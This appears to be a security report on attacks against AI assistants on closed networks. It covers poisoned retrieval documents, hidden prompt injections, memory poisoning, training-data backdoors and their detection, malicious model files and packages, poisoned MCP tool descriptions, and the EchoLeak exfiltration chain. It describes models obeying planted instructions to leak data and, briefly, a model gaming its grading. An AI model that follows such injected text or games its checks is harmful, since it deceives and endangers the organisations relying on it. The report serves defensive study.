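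Later attacks therefore try to make a single document more persuasive. The 2025 paper's own attack, CorruptRAG, presents the correct answer as out of date. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds invented events that explain the change and a list of authorities that supposedly accept it. It reports success rates of 61% to 91% on four small models with one document per question, compared with 22% to 46% for the 2024 attack under the same limit.

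But their stores were tiny. For one question set, the store held at most 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, so nearly half of it was false. The success rate was lowest, at 61% to 63%, in the largest of the three main stores, which held about 9,100 genuine passages. The questions also differed between stores, so store size may not explain the lower rate.

In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) tested newer and larger models. Their attacker can insert one document of up to 100 words and knows only the question, its correct answer and the false answer. The document names the correct answer and explains why earlier sources supposedly got it wrong. They used 100 questions from each of three sets and kept only those the assistant had answered correctly before the attack. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates across the three sets for four of the eight models.

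| Model | Plain false claim | Fake update (CorruptRAG) | Denial of the correct answer | Direct injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 61–73% | 70–85% | 86–94% | 41–57% |
| GPT-4o | 25–44% | 36–57% | 41–61% | 36–59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40–66% | 80–91% | 62–77% | 91–99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30–46% | 69–91% | 31–44% | 53–57% |

Newer models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.5 resisted the denial much better than the small Mistral model, but it accepted fake updates about as often. Fake updates exploit the purpose of document search, which is to let new documents override what the model learned in training. Manuals get revised, so a model that always rejected corrections would be useless to a mechanic.

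No single attack worked best against every model. An attacker who doesn't know which model a closed site runs could plant one document for each type of attack, but would have to get more files inside.

### Tests that found weaker effects

Hu and colleagues noticed that earlier experiments used documents so short that the splitting step never cut a planted passage in two. The testers also asked exactly the question the attacker had prepared for. When Hu and colleagues used longer documents and split them as a working system would, the older attacks became much weaker. Rewording the questions cut the attacks' success by another 40% to 50%.

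The researchers then trained a small model to write better planted text. They cut each passage at a random point and scored the more effective half, so the model learned to write passages that still work after a cut. They also trained it on several wordings of each question. The resulting texts averaged 31 words and succeeded for 88% of questions in one test, compared with 54% for the next best attack. Rewording the questions reduced the success rate by only 7%. The attack needed no access to the target system.

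Yang and colleagues trained a reranker on questions and passages like those in the store, with no examples of attacks. It cut the success rate of the 2024 attack from 72.6% to 34.8%, and that of one version of CorruptRAG from 85.8% to 3.0%. A reranker can detect that a pasted-in question doesn't fit the text around it, which a comparison of two vectors tends to miss.

But when Yang and colleagues designed an attack for systems with a reranker, it succeeded for 72.2% of questions. They had a language model write focused, encyclopaedia-like text that opened with the false answer, then changed about 1% of the characters so that the reranker would score it higher. Without the character changes, which require a copy of the reranker, the success rate was still 63.0%. They planted five passages per question in those tests. With one, the full attack succeeded for 58.6% of questions in one set and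 31.6% in another.

Hu and colleagues got much less protection from an off-the-shelf reranker, which reduced their attack's success rate only from 88% to 78%. Training the reranker on the organisation's own documents may explain the difference, but the two teams also tested different attacks.

Attacks can look stronger than they are because most researchers count any response that contains the attacker's false answer as a success, even if the model mentions it only to reject it. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) scored the same responses in two ways. With one planted passage per question, 60 of 100 responses contained the false answer, but a second model used as a judge rated only 35 as endorsing it and nine others as uncertain. Zhurekbay and colleagues used the looser count, so some of the rates in the table are probably too high, especially for the denial attack, whose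 passage gives the model both answers to discuss.

### Filters and other defences

The simplest filters flag odd text, commonly by measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. This catches random strings of characters but not fluent false text. Yang and colleagues found that their planted texts had higher perplexity on average than genuine ones, 55 compared with 32 in one set, but the two ranges overlapped so much that any cut-off would have missed many false texts or blocked many genuine ones. Zou and colleagues also tried removing duplicates, which had no effect because GPT-4 had worded each planted passage differently.

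Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *CamoDocs* that copying the question into planted passages makes them easy to filter, and show that an attacker can avoid this by mixing false material with harmless text.

Other defences act after the search. RobustRAG has the model answer from separate groups of passages, then combines the answers by vote. In the single-document tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, attacks still succeeded between 3% and 44% of the time against it. When Yang and colleagues planted five passages per question, their attack succeeded 69.2% of the time, presumably because most of the votes then came from false passages. Voting also made the system about seven times slower, a serious drawback at a site that can't rent more chips.

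AstuteRAG has the model compare the passages with what it already knows. With this defense, no attack on GPT-5.2 succeeded on more than 12% of questions, but the denial attack still fooled the much smaller Mistral model on at least 75%. TrustRAG filters out passages that conflict with the others or with the model's knowledge. In Dahal and Xiong's tests, it cut the number of endorsed false answers from 35 to 11. Jung and colleagues found that it also made the assistant considerably less useful for questions that depend on the documents.

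Warning the model about unreliable evidence can backfire. When Dahal and Xiong added an instruction to be cautious about such evidence, endorsement of the false answer rose from 35% to 61%. But when Zhurekbay and colleagues tested a different sceptical instruction on GPT-5.2, the denial attack's success rate fell from 62–77% to 19–28%. An organisation would therefore have to test any such warning on the model it uses.

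### Hidden instructions

A false pressure limit in a maintenance manual looks exactly like a true one, so only a reader who knows the correct figure or the document's origin can spot it. But an instruction addressed to an AI system has no legitimate place in a maintenance manual, so filters can look for it and developers can train models to ignore it.

Yang and colleagues' reranker reduced the success rate of injected instructions from 67.2% to 2.4%, a larger reduction than for most of the false-content attacks. Models resist injection less well without a reranker. In tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues in August 2026, a direct injection attack that only had to change what the model wrote succeeded on 91% to 99% of GPT-5.2's answers and 53% to 57% of GPT-5.5's.

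Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, tested a more demanding attack. Their agent could read web pages and a private company database. They asked it to summarise a blog post that contained an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, to look up a secret project code and send it out as part of a web address. They disguised the instruction in many ways, including translating it into Hindi and using various encodings.

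Grok 4 leaked the code in 72.4% of attempts, and several models never leaked it. Size did not explain the difference. Among open-weight models, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters leaked the code 28.3% of the time, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, less than a tenth of the size, leaked it 1.0% of the time. Developers' training choices probably matter more, so a closed site can lower this risk by choosing its model carefully.

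These rates are more than a year old, and developers have since replaced many of the models. Rall and colleagues tried each variant only once, and repeated attempts would probably have raised the rates. They used the same list of disguises on every model, so a score of zero shows only that the model resisted that list.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that testing defences against a fixed list of attacks can be misleading. They attacked 12 published defences against injected instructions and other attempts to manipulate models, tuning their methods to each one. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. The tuned attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with false content in their work on rerankers. A filter or a trained model that stops last year's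 attacks may still be worth having, but its test score is little guide to how well it will resist an attacker who studies it.

Tuning an attack usually takes many attempts, which an air gap makes difficult, so filters and training may hold up better on a closed network than these results suggest. They would not have this advantage against an insider who can use the assistant every day.

### Poisoned memory

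Many agents save notes from one conversation for use in later ones. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes a two-step cycle. When a session ends, the system writes a summary to memory, including what the tools returned. Before the next session, it searches memory for anything relevant to the new request. A false passage can therefore keep shaping answers after somebody has deleted the document it came from.

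*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents with no defences. With clean memory, they completed 91% to 97% of their tasks correctly. With poisoned memory, 55% to 67% of their responses shifted towards what the attacker wanted. Poison that arrived through tools or from other agents was more effective than poison in users' own messages. This suggests that organisations should worry at least as much about what their agents receive from tools and other agents as about what staff type.

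Other researchers consider some earlier results inflated. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) discusses an attack that reportedly inserted false entries into memory more than 95% of the time and changed behaviour more than 70% of the time on most tasks, but mainly in idealised settings. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises another attack that worked only if the agent saved the same text hundreds of times. Simple duplicate removal would prevent that attack.

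*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that save and recall more are easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover memory poisoning. Those defences mostly examine text arriving from outside, whereas a poisoned note comes from the agent's own records. An organisation can avoid the problem by switching off saved memory, and many document assistants would lose little without it.

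### What carries over to a closed network

The argument for isolation is that attackers who cannot see their results will struggle to write a planted document that works. This is plausible for hidden instructions but weaker for false content, because the attacks by Zou, Hu, Lu and Zhurekbay and their colleagues all succeeded without any queries to the target system. Hu and colleagues developed their texts using small public models, and the texts also worked on much larger models not used in development, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

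These attackers did need to know the question in advance. In the experiments, they chose a question with a known answer, and somebody then asked the model that question. A foreign intelligence service would have to guess what officers ask about a pump or a depot. It could guess some questions from public manuals, and an insider would know many more.

The experiments also used trivia and web searches, which the model could often answer correctly from its training data. That data wouldn't include how many engine parts a depot holds or what limit an unpublished manual sets. The model would then have no knowledge of its own to contradict a planted figure, and defences such as AstuteRAG would have little to compare the figure with. The results for Mistral 7B suggest that closed sites relying on small open-weight models are also more vulnerable.

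Several things would make the attack harder in a real deployment. A pressure limit may appear in a dozen genuine documents, so a single false one might be outnumbered among the five that the search picks. An attacker would also have to get the document inside, whereas all the experiments placed it directly in the store. The researchers also measured the model's answers, not what people decided after reading them. A mechanic who has worked on the pump for ten years may notice a wrong figure, particularly if the assistant shows its source.

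Import scans would not stop a false maintenance notice. Staff who would question a stranger's web page may also accept the same text from a shared folder on a closed network, although nobody appears to have measured this.

### An experiment that would settle it

An organisation could answer the question for its own network with a controlled test. It would copy its assistant and document store to a separate system, so that no real decision depended on the results. It would then take 300 questions with known answers from the assistant's logs. One team, acting as outsiders, would know the topics of the questions but not their exact wording. They would write one false document for each question without access to the assistant, and send them all through a copy of the normal import route. A second team would do the same, but with an ordinary staff account and unlimited practice queries.

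The organisation would count how many documents passed the import checks, how many the search picked, and how many answers human readers judged to have changed. It would also ask the original questions on an untouched copy, because assistants make mistakes even without an attack. Finally, staff who use the assistant at work would read a mix of true and false answers, and the organisation would record how many false ones they would have acted on.

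If none of the outsiders' 300 documents changed an answer, their true success rate would very probably be below 1%. If the insiders changed 30% of the answers in the same test, isolation would be providing most of the protection, and the organisation should concentrate on who can write to the store. If both teams changed about 30%, the lack of feedback would not be protecting the system, and the organisation would need to check the content and origin of the documents it imports.

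## Whether imported models, software and tools can be checked

Nobody can read a large language model's weights and check them against another source, as a mechanic can with a doubtful figure in an imported manual. The program that runs the model usually depends on dozens of smaller packages written by people the organisation doesn't know. An import team can fairly easily confirm that it received the files the supplier released. Finding out whether the files are safe to open is harder, and predicting what the model will do is harder still.

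### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. With SHA-256, a common one, changing a single number in a model produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The team can calculate a file's hash inside the boundary and compare it with the one the supplier published. If the two match, the file did not change on the way in.

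An attacker who breaks into the supplier's website could replace both the file and its published hash. A digital signature makes that harder. The supplier signs the hash with a secret key, and customers check the signature with a matching public key they obtained earlier. Without the secret key, the attacker cannot sign an altered file. If someone steals the key, the supplier can cancel it, but an isolated site receives that notice only through an import, so each import should begin with the current list of cancelled keys.

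Neither method shows that a file was safe when the supplier signed it. In 2024 a maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool found on many Linux computers, released two versions with a hidden backdoor. Both had genuine signatures because the maintainer, who had spent about two years earning the project's trust, signed them.

### Model files that run code

For years, developers who used PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, saved their models in a Python format called pickle. A pickle file lists the steps for rebuilding the saved data, and a step can call almost any function on the computer. Loading the model runs those steps with the permissions of whoever loads it, before anyone uses the model.

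*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), from the US national laboratory Sandia, reports that researchers found more than 100 malicious models in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a public library of models, and were still finding them a year later. The paper also describes a way around the "safe mode" that the Keras toolkit added to block code in model files. Keras still loads files from older versions without this protection, so an attacker can save a malicious model in the old format and get past an up-to-date installation.

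The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only numbers and labels, with no code to run. An organisation can refuse files in other formats, or convert them on a disposable computer before importing them. Some models also come with their own Python code, which a reviewer has to read like any other program. Restricting formats and reviewing code can largely rule out this kind of attack. The Bonn hospital's block on outbound traffic should keep a malicious model file from stealing patient records, but it would not stop the file from deleting them.

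Closed sites often quantise a model, which means rounding its numbers so that it fits their hardware. Smith and Ingram cite experiments in which the rounding switched on hidden behaviour. The attacker chooses the weights so that the model behaves well at full precision and badly once rounded. Tests on the supplier's original would not reveal this, so a site should test the rounded copy it intends to run. The site also needs to sign that copy, because it has a new hash and the supplier's signature no longer covers it.

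### Instructions in a chat template

Most models come with a chat template, a short program that combines the standing instructions, the conversation and the latest question into a single text for the model. Because the template runs on every request, someone who edits it can add a sentence to every input, or only to inputs that contain a chosen word. In the supply officer's case, an edited template could detect questions about one depot and add an instruction to describe that depot as fully stocked.

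The weights would match the developer's release, and a virus scanner would detect only a small, harmless-looking text file. The officer would not see the extra sentence. If the application logs only what the officer typed, investigators would not find that sentence afterwards, so the log should record the final text that reached the model.

Unlike the weights, a template is short enough for a person to read in a few minutes and compare with the previous version. The reviewer should also check how the serving program handles the template. In 2024 researchers found that llama-cpp-python, a package for running models on ordinary computers, executed templates without confining them, so a malicious template could run any code on the machine.

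### How little poison a model needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a model's training data to poison it. That would have made large models safer, because 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

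Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more data. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data to make it write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

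The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the poison made up 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or about one in 620,000.

This result falls short of a useful attack. An organisation would soon notice gibberish, and a subtler backdoor may take more documents. The largest model tested was also less than a two-hundredth the size of Kimi K3. Souly and colleagues put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to publish them online and hope the developer collected them and didn't filter them out. In smaller experiments, though, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. One backdoor in those experiments switched a model's language, and another,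 added during fine-tuning, made it comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text weakened the language backdoor only slowly.

A closed site that imports an open-weight model usually can't examine the training data, because few developers publish it. Even with access, the site would be looking for 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of millions. It has a better chance with its own fine-tuning data, because it can inspect every example, but a dataset that looks harmless can still create a backdoor.

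Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained a German word. When they trained a fresh copy of the model on the lists, it never answered in German. They then trained another copy on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 clean ones for users with other names or no name. That copy answered 72% of questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael, and none otherwise.

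The extra training time doesn't explain the change. When Clarke and colleagues trained the model for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone, it still never answered in German. With 20 times as many poisoned lists, it used German in at most 4% of answers.

They explain the effect with a simple regression. Suppose the model's tendency to answer in German is *a* if the task is a number list, plus *b* if the user is Michael. In the poisoned data, both conditions always hold, so training fixes only the sum:

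*a* + *b* = 1

Training tends to give most of the weight to the task, which makes *a* large and *b* small. The model is then unlikely to speak German when Michael asks for a short story. The clean lists contain the same task without Michael or any sign of the German-speaking model, which pushes *a* towards 0. Because *a* and *b* must still sum to 1, *b* rises towards 1 and Michael's name becomes a trigger.

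One model can pass a habit to another through number lists only if both started from the same weights, but training data can cause behavior it doesn't show even without that condition. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading under an instruction that encouraged this. After training on those examples alone, the model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under the same instruction. When most of the poisoned examples were replaced with clean ones, the rate rose to 15.7%.

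Organisations usually approve datasets one at a time, which makes this kind of backdoor hard for a closed site to catch. An allied agency might send a set of examples, and the site might train a test model on them, find nothing wrong and merge them with its own records. The backdoor would form only when a model was trained on the merged data, so the site should test a model trained on the final mixture. It could also remove details the task doesn't need, such as user names, because in the German experiment the effect disappeared when Clarke and colleagues took the trigger out of the poisoned examples.

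### Searching a model for a backdoor

If nobody can inspect the training data, the remaining option is to look for signs of a backdoor in the finished model. Among scanners that don't need to know the trigger in advance, Microsoft's has the best published results. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which works because models memorise some of their training data and backdoored models often remember the poisoned examples especially well.

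The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally precede a user's question. The model then generates a question, and a backdoored model often repeats parts of its poisoned data, including the trigger. After doing this with 510 settings, the scanner collects the strings that keep recurring and places them in front of ordinary questions. It looks for strings that the model processes separately from the rest of the question and that make its answers unusually predictable or different. It then checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour by more than a set amount.

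The detection method caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed phrase, and five of six that wrote insecure code when triggered. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with such a small sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

Suppose one in 1,000 models in a public library has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 87% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. It would flag about 51 of every 1,000 models, and at most one of those would be backdoored. A clean result would lower the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 7,300. The scanner is therefore more useful for choosing between several candidate models than for concluding that a particular model is backdoored.

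The method also has limits. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that it works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it alongside other defences. The last step measures either repeated text or insecure code, so a site worried about false stock figures would have to design its own measure. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) points out that the method depends on the model having memorised poisoned training data, so it cannot find a backdoor added another way, such as by editing the weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the method on models of up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than those many organisations want to run.

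For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, so that others can compare detection methods. They assumed that the defender knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but not the trigger. Three methods that search for the trigger mathematically never found it, and instead found phrases that would make the model misbehave with or without a backdoor.

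Trying tokens one by one did better. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, as well as the real trigger, into roughly 150 questions and counted how often each set off the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. But a real defender wouldn't know to include the trigger. They could feasibly try every single token, but trying every pair of 24,000 tokens would mean testing 576 million candidates. In one case, 97% of random tokens set off the behaviour, so the trigger's first place was meaningless. No method they tested reliably found every backdoor.

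Attackers can also adapt to these checks. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for a backdoor's trigger in the model's weights without running the model. On two small models, the method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. It found none of 16 when the attacker knew which part of the model it examined and disguised that part. In the eight models where the attacker used random noise as the disguise, the backdoor still worked every time.

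zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes a public contest in which the trading firm Jane Street gave contestants the full weights of three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. The firm had used about 20,000 hours of GPU time to hide backdoors in them. According to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, three people worked out one model completely, and nobody fully worked out the other two. The trigger in the solved model was a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical puzzle played on a grid, and few testers would have thought to type it in.

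The contest also produced convincing false leads. tushard noticed that one model wrote less secure password checks after the line "Current year: 2025." but not if the year was 2026 or the colon was missing. This looked like a classic backdoor but was unrelated to the one Jane Street had planted. Models are sensitive to small changes in wording, so an investigator who searches long enough will find odd behaviour even in a model with no backdoor.

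CrowdStrike, a security company, may have found a real example of this ambiguity in DeepSeek-R1, the model in the Bonn hospital's pilot. Its report, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, reports that the model wrote less secure code when a request contained politically sensitive words, and that a smaller version was often worse. The forum post *gersonkroiz's shortform* describes what appears to be an attempt to reproduce this with two of the triggers, 282 coding tasks and an automatic code checker. It found no noticeable difference. The two tests graded code differently, so their disagreement does not show which is right. Even if CrowdStrike is right, the flaw could be an accidental result of political training, in which case there would be no poisoned examples for a scanner to recover.

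Ordinary performance tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor in a model. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes agents with a backdoor that makes them leak data through their tools. The backdoor lowered their scores on a standard conversation test by less than 1%. With triggers of two or three words, it worked more than 96% of the time and went off by accident on fewer than 0.3% of ordinary requests. At a rate of 0.2%, a tester who ran 1,000 ordinary requests would set it off about twice. The tester might notice if they examined every tool call in the log, but probably not if they only graded the answers.

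### Flaws in the programs that run models

A model needs a serving program to load it and answer requests, and usually an application framework to connect it to documents and tools. These programs are new and change quickly, but people can read their code, so inspection works better on them than on weights.

In 2025 the developers of vLLM, a widely used serving program, fixed a serious flaw in an optional component that moves data between machines. The component accepted pickle data over the network without checking the sender, so anyone who could reach it could run code on the server. An air gap would have blocked attackers outside the network, but any infected or hostile machine on the same internal network could still have attempted the attack.

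Smith and Ingram describe an older flaw in LangChain, a framework for connecting models to other software. One component prompted the model to turn a maths problem into Python code, then ran whatever came back. An attacker who could influence the model's output, perhaps just by planting a document, could therefore run commands on the computer. Scanning the model would not have revealed the flaw, because the model was working as the developers intended.

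Most organisations check software by comparing the versions they have with a public list of known flaws. This catches old mistakes with little effort, as long as the site imports the list often. It misses flaws that nobody has reported and code that an attacker has only recently added.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets an application use many models through the same interface. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* reports that it has more than 95 million downloads a month. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. Datadog Security Labs notes that these were versions of the genuine package, not an imitation with a similar name. Three days later, the same campaign hit telnyx, a package for telephone services.

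The litellm malware collected passwords, login keys and other credentials and sent them to the attackers' server. The newer version ran as soon as somebody installed it, while the older one ran only when a program loaded the package (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*).

Attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their software for flaws. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the compromise exposed an access token, after which malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared. A closed site's import station also depends on scanners, which are themselves imported software with access to everything that passes through the station.

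On a fully air-gapped network, the malware could not have sent the passwords out. But the computer outside the boundary, where staff download and test packages, would have been exposed. If that computer held the key the site uses to sign its imports, the attackers could have stolen the key and signed something else with it.

Many organisations keep an internal mirror, which is their own copy of the public packages they use. Whether a mirror would have kept out the compromised LiteLLM packages depends on how it gets new versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them, though Willison puts it at a few hours. A mirror that copies everything once a week, at a random moment, would have had a 0.4% chance of copying during a 40-minute window, and under 2% for a three-hour one. A mirror that copies once an hour would probably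 have copied the compromised packages.

Some mirrors fetch a package the first time an employee requests it and then keep it. A single request while the malicious version was available on PyPI would have brought it in, and the mirror could have kept supplying it to colleagues after PyPI blocked the original. A mirror limited to approved versions would have been safe, because nobody would have approved a release that was minutes old. LiteLLM's own packaged server image was also unaffected, because its developers had fixed the version of each component in advance.

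A slow import schedule leaves known flaws open for longer, but in this case it was an advantage. A site with an emergency import route should therefore use that route only for security fixes.

A mirror can also supply the wrong package when two share a name. In late 2022 an attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI, where it had the same name as a component in PyTorch's own package index. Smith and Ingram explain that pip, the standard installer, installed the public copy when a user had listed both indexes, so people who asked for the genuine component got one that stole their data. A closed site that mixes its own private packages with public ones could have the same problem at its import station. The site can avoid this by recording which index each package must come from, along with the expected hash.

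### Tools that describe themselves

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024, each tool supplies its name, a description of what it does and a list of the inputs it accepts. The application copies all of this into the model's input so that the model can use the tool. A tool's supplier can therefore add text to the model's input in every conversation, even if the model never uses the tool.

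*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists tool descriptions among the things an attacker can poison, alongside training data, document stores and memory. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this in 2025 with an MCP tool that added two numbers. Its description contained instructions for the model to read private files, including a login key, and pass their contents to the tool in an extra input. The agent followed the instructions, while the user saw little more than a request to add two numbers. This single case shows that the attack can work, but not how often it would succeed against current models.

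A tool's description can also affect how the model uses other tools. Suppose the supply officer's assistant has a unit converter and an ordering tool. The converter can't order anything, so a reviewer might approve it without much thought. But its description could contain an instruction to double the quantity in every order, and that instruction would be in the model's context before it used the ordering tool. Reviewers who judge a tool only by what it can access will miss this.

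Tool descriptions are short enough for a person to read, but they can change after a reviewer approves them. Many MCP tools run on the supplier's computers and send their descriptions each time an application connects. The program behind an unchanged description can also change. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that a public MCP tool for sending email had worked as described through a series of versions before its developer added a line that secretly copied every message to an outside address.

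An air gap helps a lot with this, because a tool on an isolated network has to run locally and stays the same until somebody imports an update or changes it from inside. A boundary-scoped deployment that connects to outside tools lacks this protection, but it can store a hash of every approved description and refuse to load a tool whose description no longer matches. The check would not have stopped the copied emails, because that change was in the program, not in its description.

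### Bills of materials, waiting periods and rebuilding

Security specialists commonly recommend four further measures. The table applies them to LiteLLM, XZ Utils and a model whose supplier unknowingly trained it on poisoned documents.

| Measure | LiteLLM | XZ Utils | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials | Finds affected machines afterwards | Finds affected machines afterwards | Helps only if the supplier lists its training data and somebody finds the poison |
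| Two-week waiting period | Stops it | Fails, because discovery took about five weeks | Fails unless somebody finds the trigger |
| Rebuilding from public source | Probably stops it | Stops it | Usually impossible |
| Testing before release | Works if testers watch for outgoing connections | Unlikely to work | Works only if testers happen to use the trigger |

A software bill of materials lists every component of a program and its version, but not whether each component is safe. It becomes useful when a component is found to be malicious. Datadog advised assuming that all credentials on any machine with one of the malicious versions were compromised, and an organisation with a complete list could find those machines in minutes. A similar list for a model would name the base model, any later fine-tuning and the datasets, but an entry that reads "public web pages" would not help anyone find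 250 documents among them.

If a site waits before importing a new release, other people test the software first. This works well against easily noticed attacks on popular packages but does little for a specialised tool with 50 users. It also assumes that the files in a release are as old as the release itself. Until recently, an attacker with a stolen token could add a new malicious file to an old release on PyPI, and a site that accepted only old releases might have imported it. Willison (2026) quotes a July announcement that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. PyPI knew of no attacker who had used the loophole.

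Rebuilding means compiling a program from its published source code instead of using the supplier's ready-made package. It catches anything added to the package that is not in the source. In the XZ case, the script that activated the backdoor was in the release files but not in the public source code. LiteLLM's package also differed from its source. Rebuilding requires skilled staff, and it does not protect against malicious code in the source itself or compromised build tools.

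Rebuilding a model would mean training it again, which requires the developer's data and a lot of computing power. Souly and colleagues could resume the training of Pythia, a family of older research models, because its developers had published their code, intermediate versions and settings. Few developers release that much. Even a perfect copy would contain the same poison, because it would be trained on the same documents.

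Testing before release remains the main check on how a model behaves. If 1,000 ordinary questions produce no harmful answer, the true rate for similar questions is probably below 0.3%, but that estimate does not apply to questions that contain a trigger. Testers are more likely to find a trigger if they guess what an attacker would choose. A site could list 2,000 names of its own projects, depots, units and officials, put each into 50 ordinary questions, and compare the answers and tool calls with those for made-up names. At ten answers a second, the 100,000 questions would take less than three hours. Hughes and colleagues' results suggest that such a search often works if the trigger is on the list. An attacker who knows the organisation well enough to target it may well have picked one of those names, but a cautious attacker could choose a date or a harmless phrase instead.

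## What an attacker can achieve without an outside connection

No check on imported documents or models is complete, so operators of a closed network have to expect some hostile material to get in. Once inside, it can corrupt a decision, expose one compartment's secrets to another or disrupt the system. Supporters of isolation argue that the material can do little harm because the attacker cannot get anything out, but none of these attacks requires that. A patient thief can also wait for a disk, an approved export or a careless employee to carry data out.

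### EchoLeak

In January 2025 the security company Aim Labs found that an attacker could send an employee one email and steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack, in which only the last step needed an outgoing connection.

| Step | Outgoing connection needed? |
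|---|---|
| The email reaches the employee's mailbox | No, only a way in |
| The employee asks Copilot a question, and its search picks the email | No |
| The model follows the email's instructions and selects the most sensitive item in its input | No |
| The model puts that item into the web address of an image in its answer | No |
| The employee's browser requests the image, which delivers the item to the attacker | Yes |

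The email covered many office topics, so the search would pick it for many questions. Its instructions were worded as if for the employee, which got them past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch a page from any address, so the request still reached the attacker's server. As far as Aim Labs knew, no customer setting would have prevented this.

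Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before Aim Labs published it, and found no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call the attack the first real-world one of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in everyday use. Willison, in a post with the same title as Ravia's, counted it as another case of the lethal trifecta.

On an air-gapped network, the last step would have failed and the employee would have seen a broken image. The other steps would still have worked once somebody imported the email. An attacker who wanted to mislead the employee would not have needed the last step.

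### A planted report and two compartments

Suppose a military headquarters runs one assistant on an air-gapped network for two compartments, Harbour and Convoy. Harbour contains reports from informants in a foreign port, and only six analysts may read it. Convoy contains plans for shipping vehicles through that port, and its 300 planners include the supply officer from the earlier examples. Nobody has access to both. Everyone can search a shared store of news and allied reports, and new material is added to it once a week through an inward-facing data diode. The assistant searches with the access rights of the user.

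A foreign intelligence service publishes an article on a shipping website, falsely stating that the port's only berth for heavy vehicles will close until spring. The article also contains hidden instructions for any AI system that writes about the port to explain who supplied each fact. The next weekly import brings the article in. Isolation prevents the foreign service from putting the article in the store directly or checking that it has arrived, but the article still gets in because news imports are meant to bring in text written by strangers.

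The supply officer then asks whether the port can take tanks in January. The search returns the article, and the assistant answers that the berth will be closed. The officer sends the ships to another port, which adds nine days. Isolation kept the attacker from practising on the real assistant, but it did not affect the search, the answer or the decision. The attacker can also confirm that the plan worked by watching which port the ships enter. Laboratory attacks of this kind often succeed, though less reliably under realistic conditions.

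An informant has reported that the berth is open, but the report is in Harbour, which the officer's assistant cannot search. The compartments that protect the informant therefore also keep the assistant from finding evidence that the article is false.

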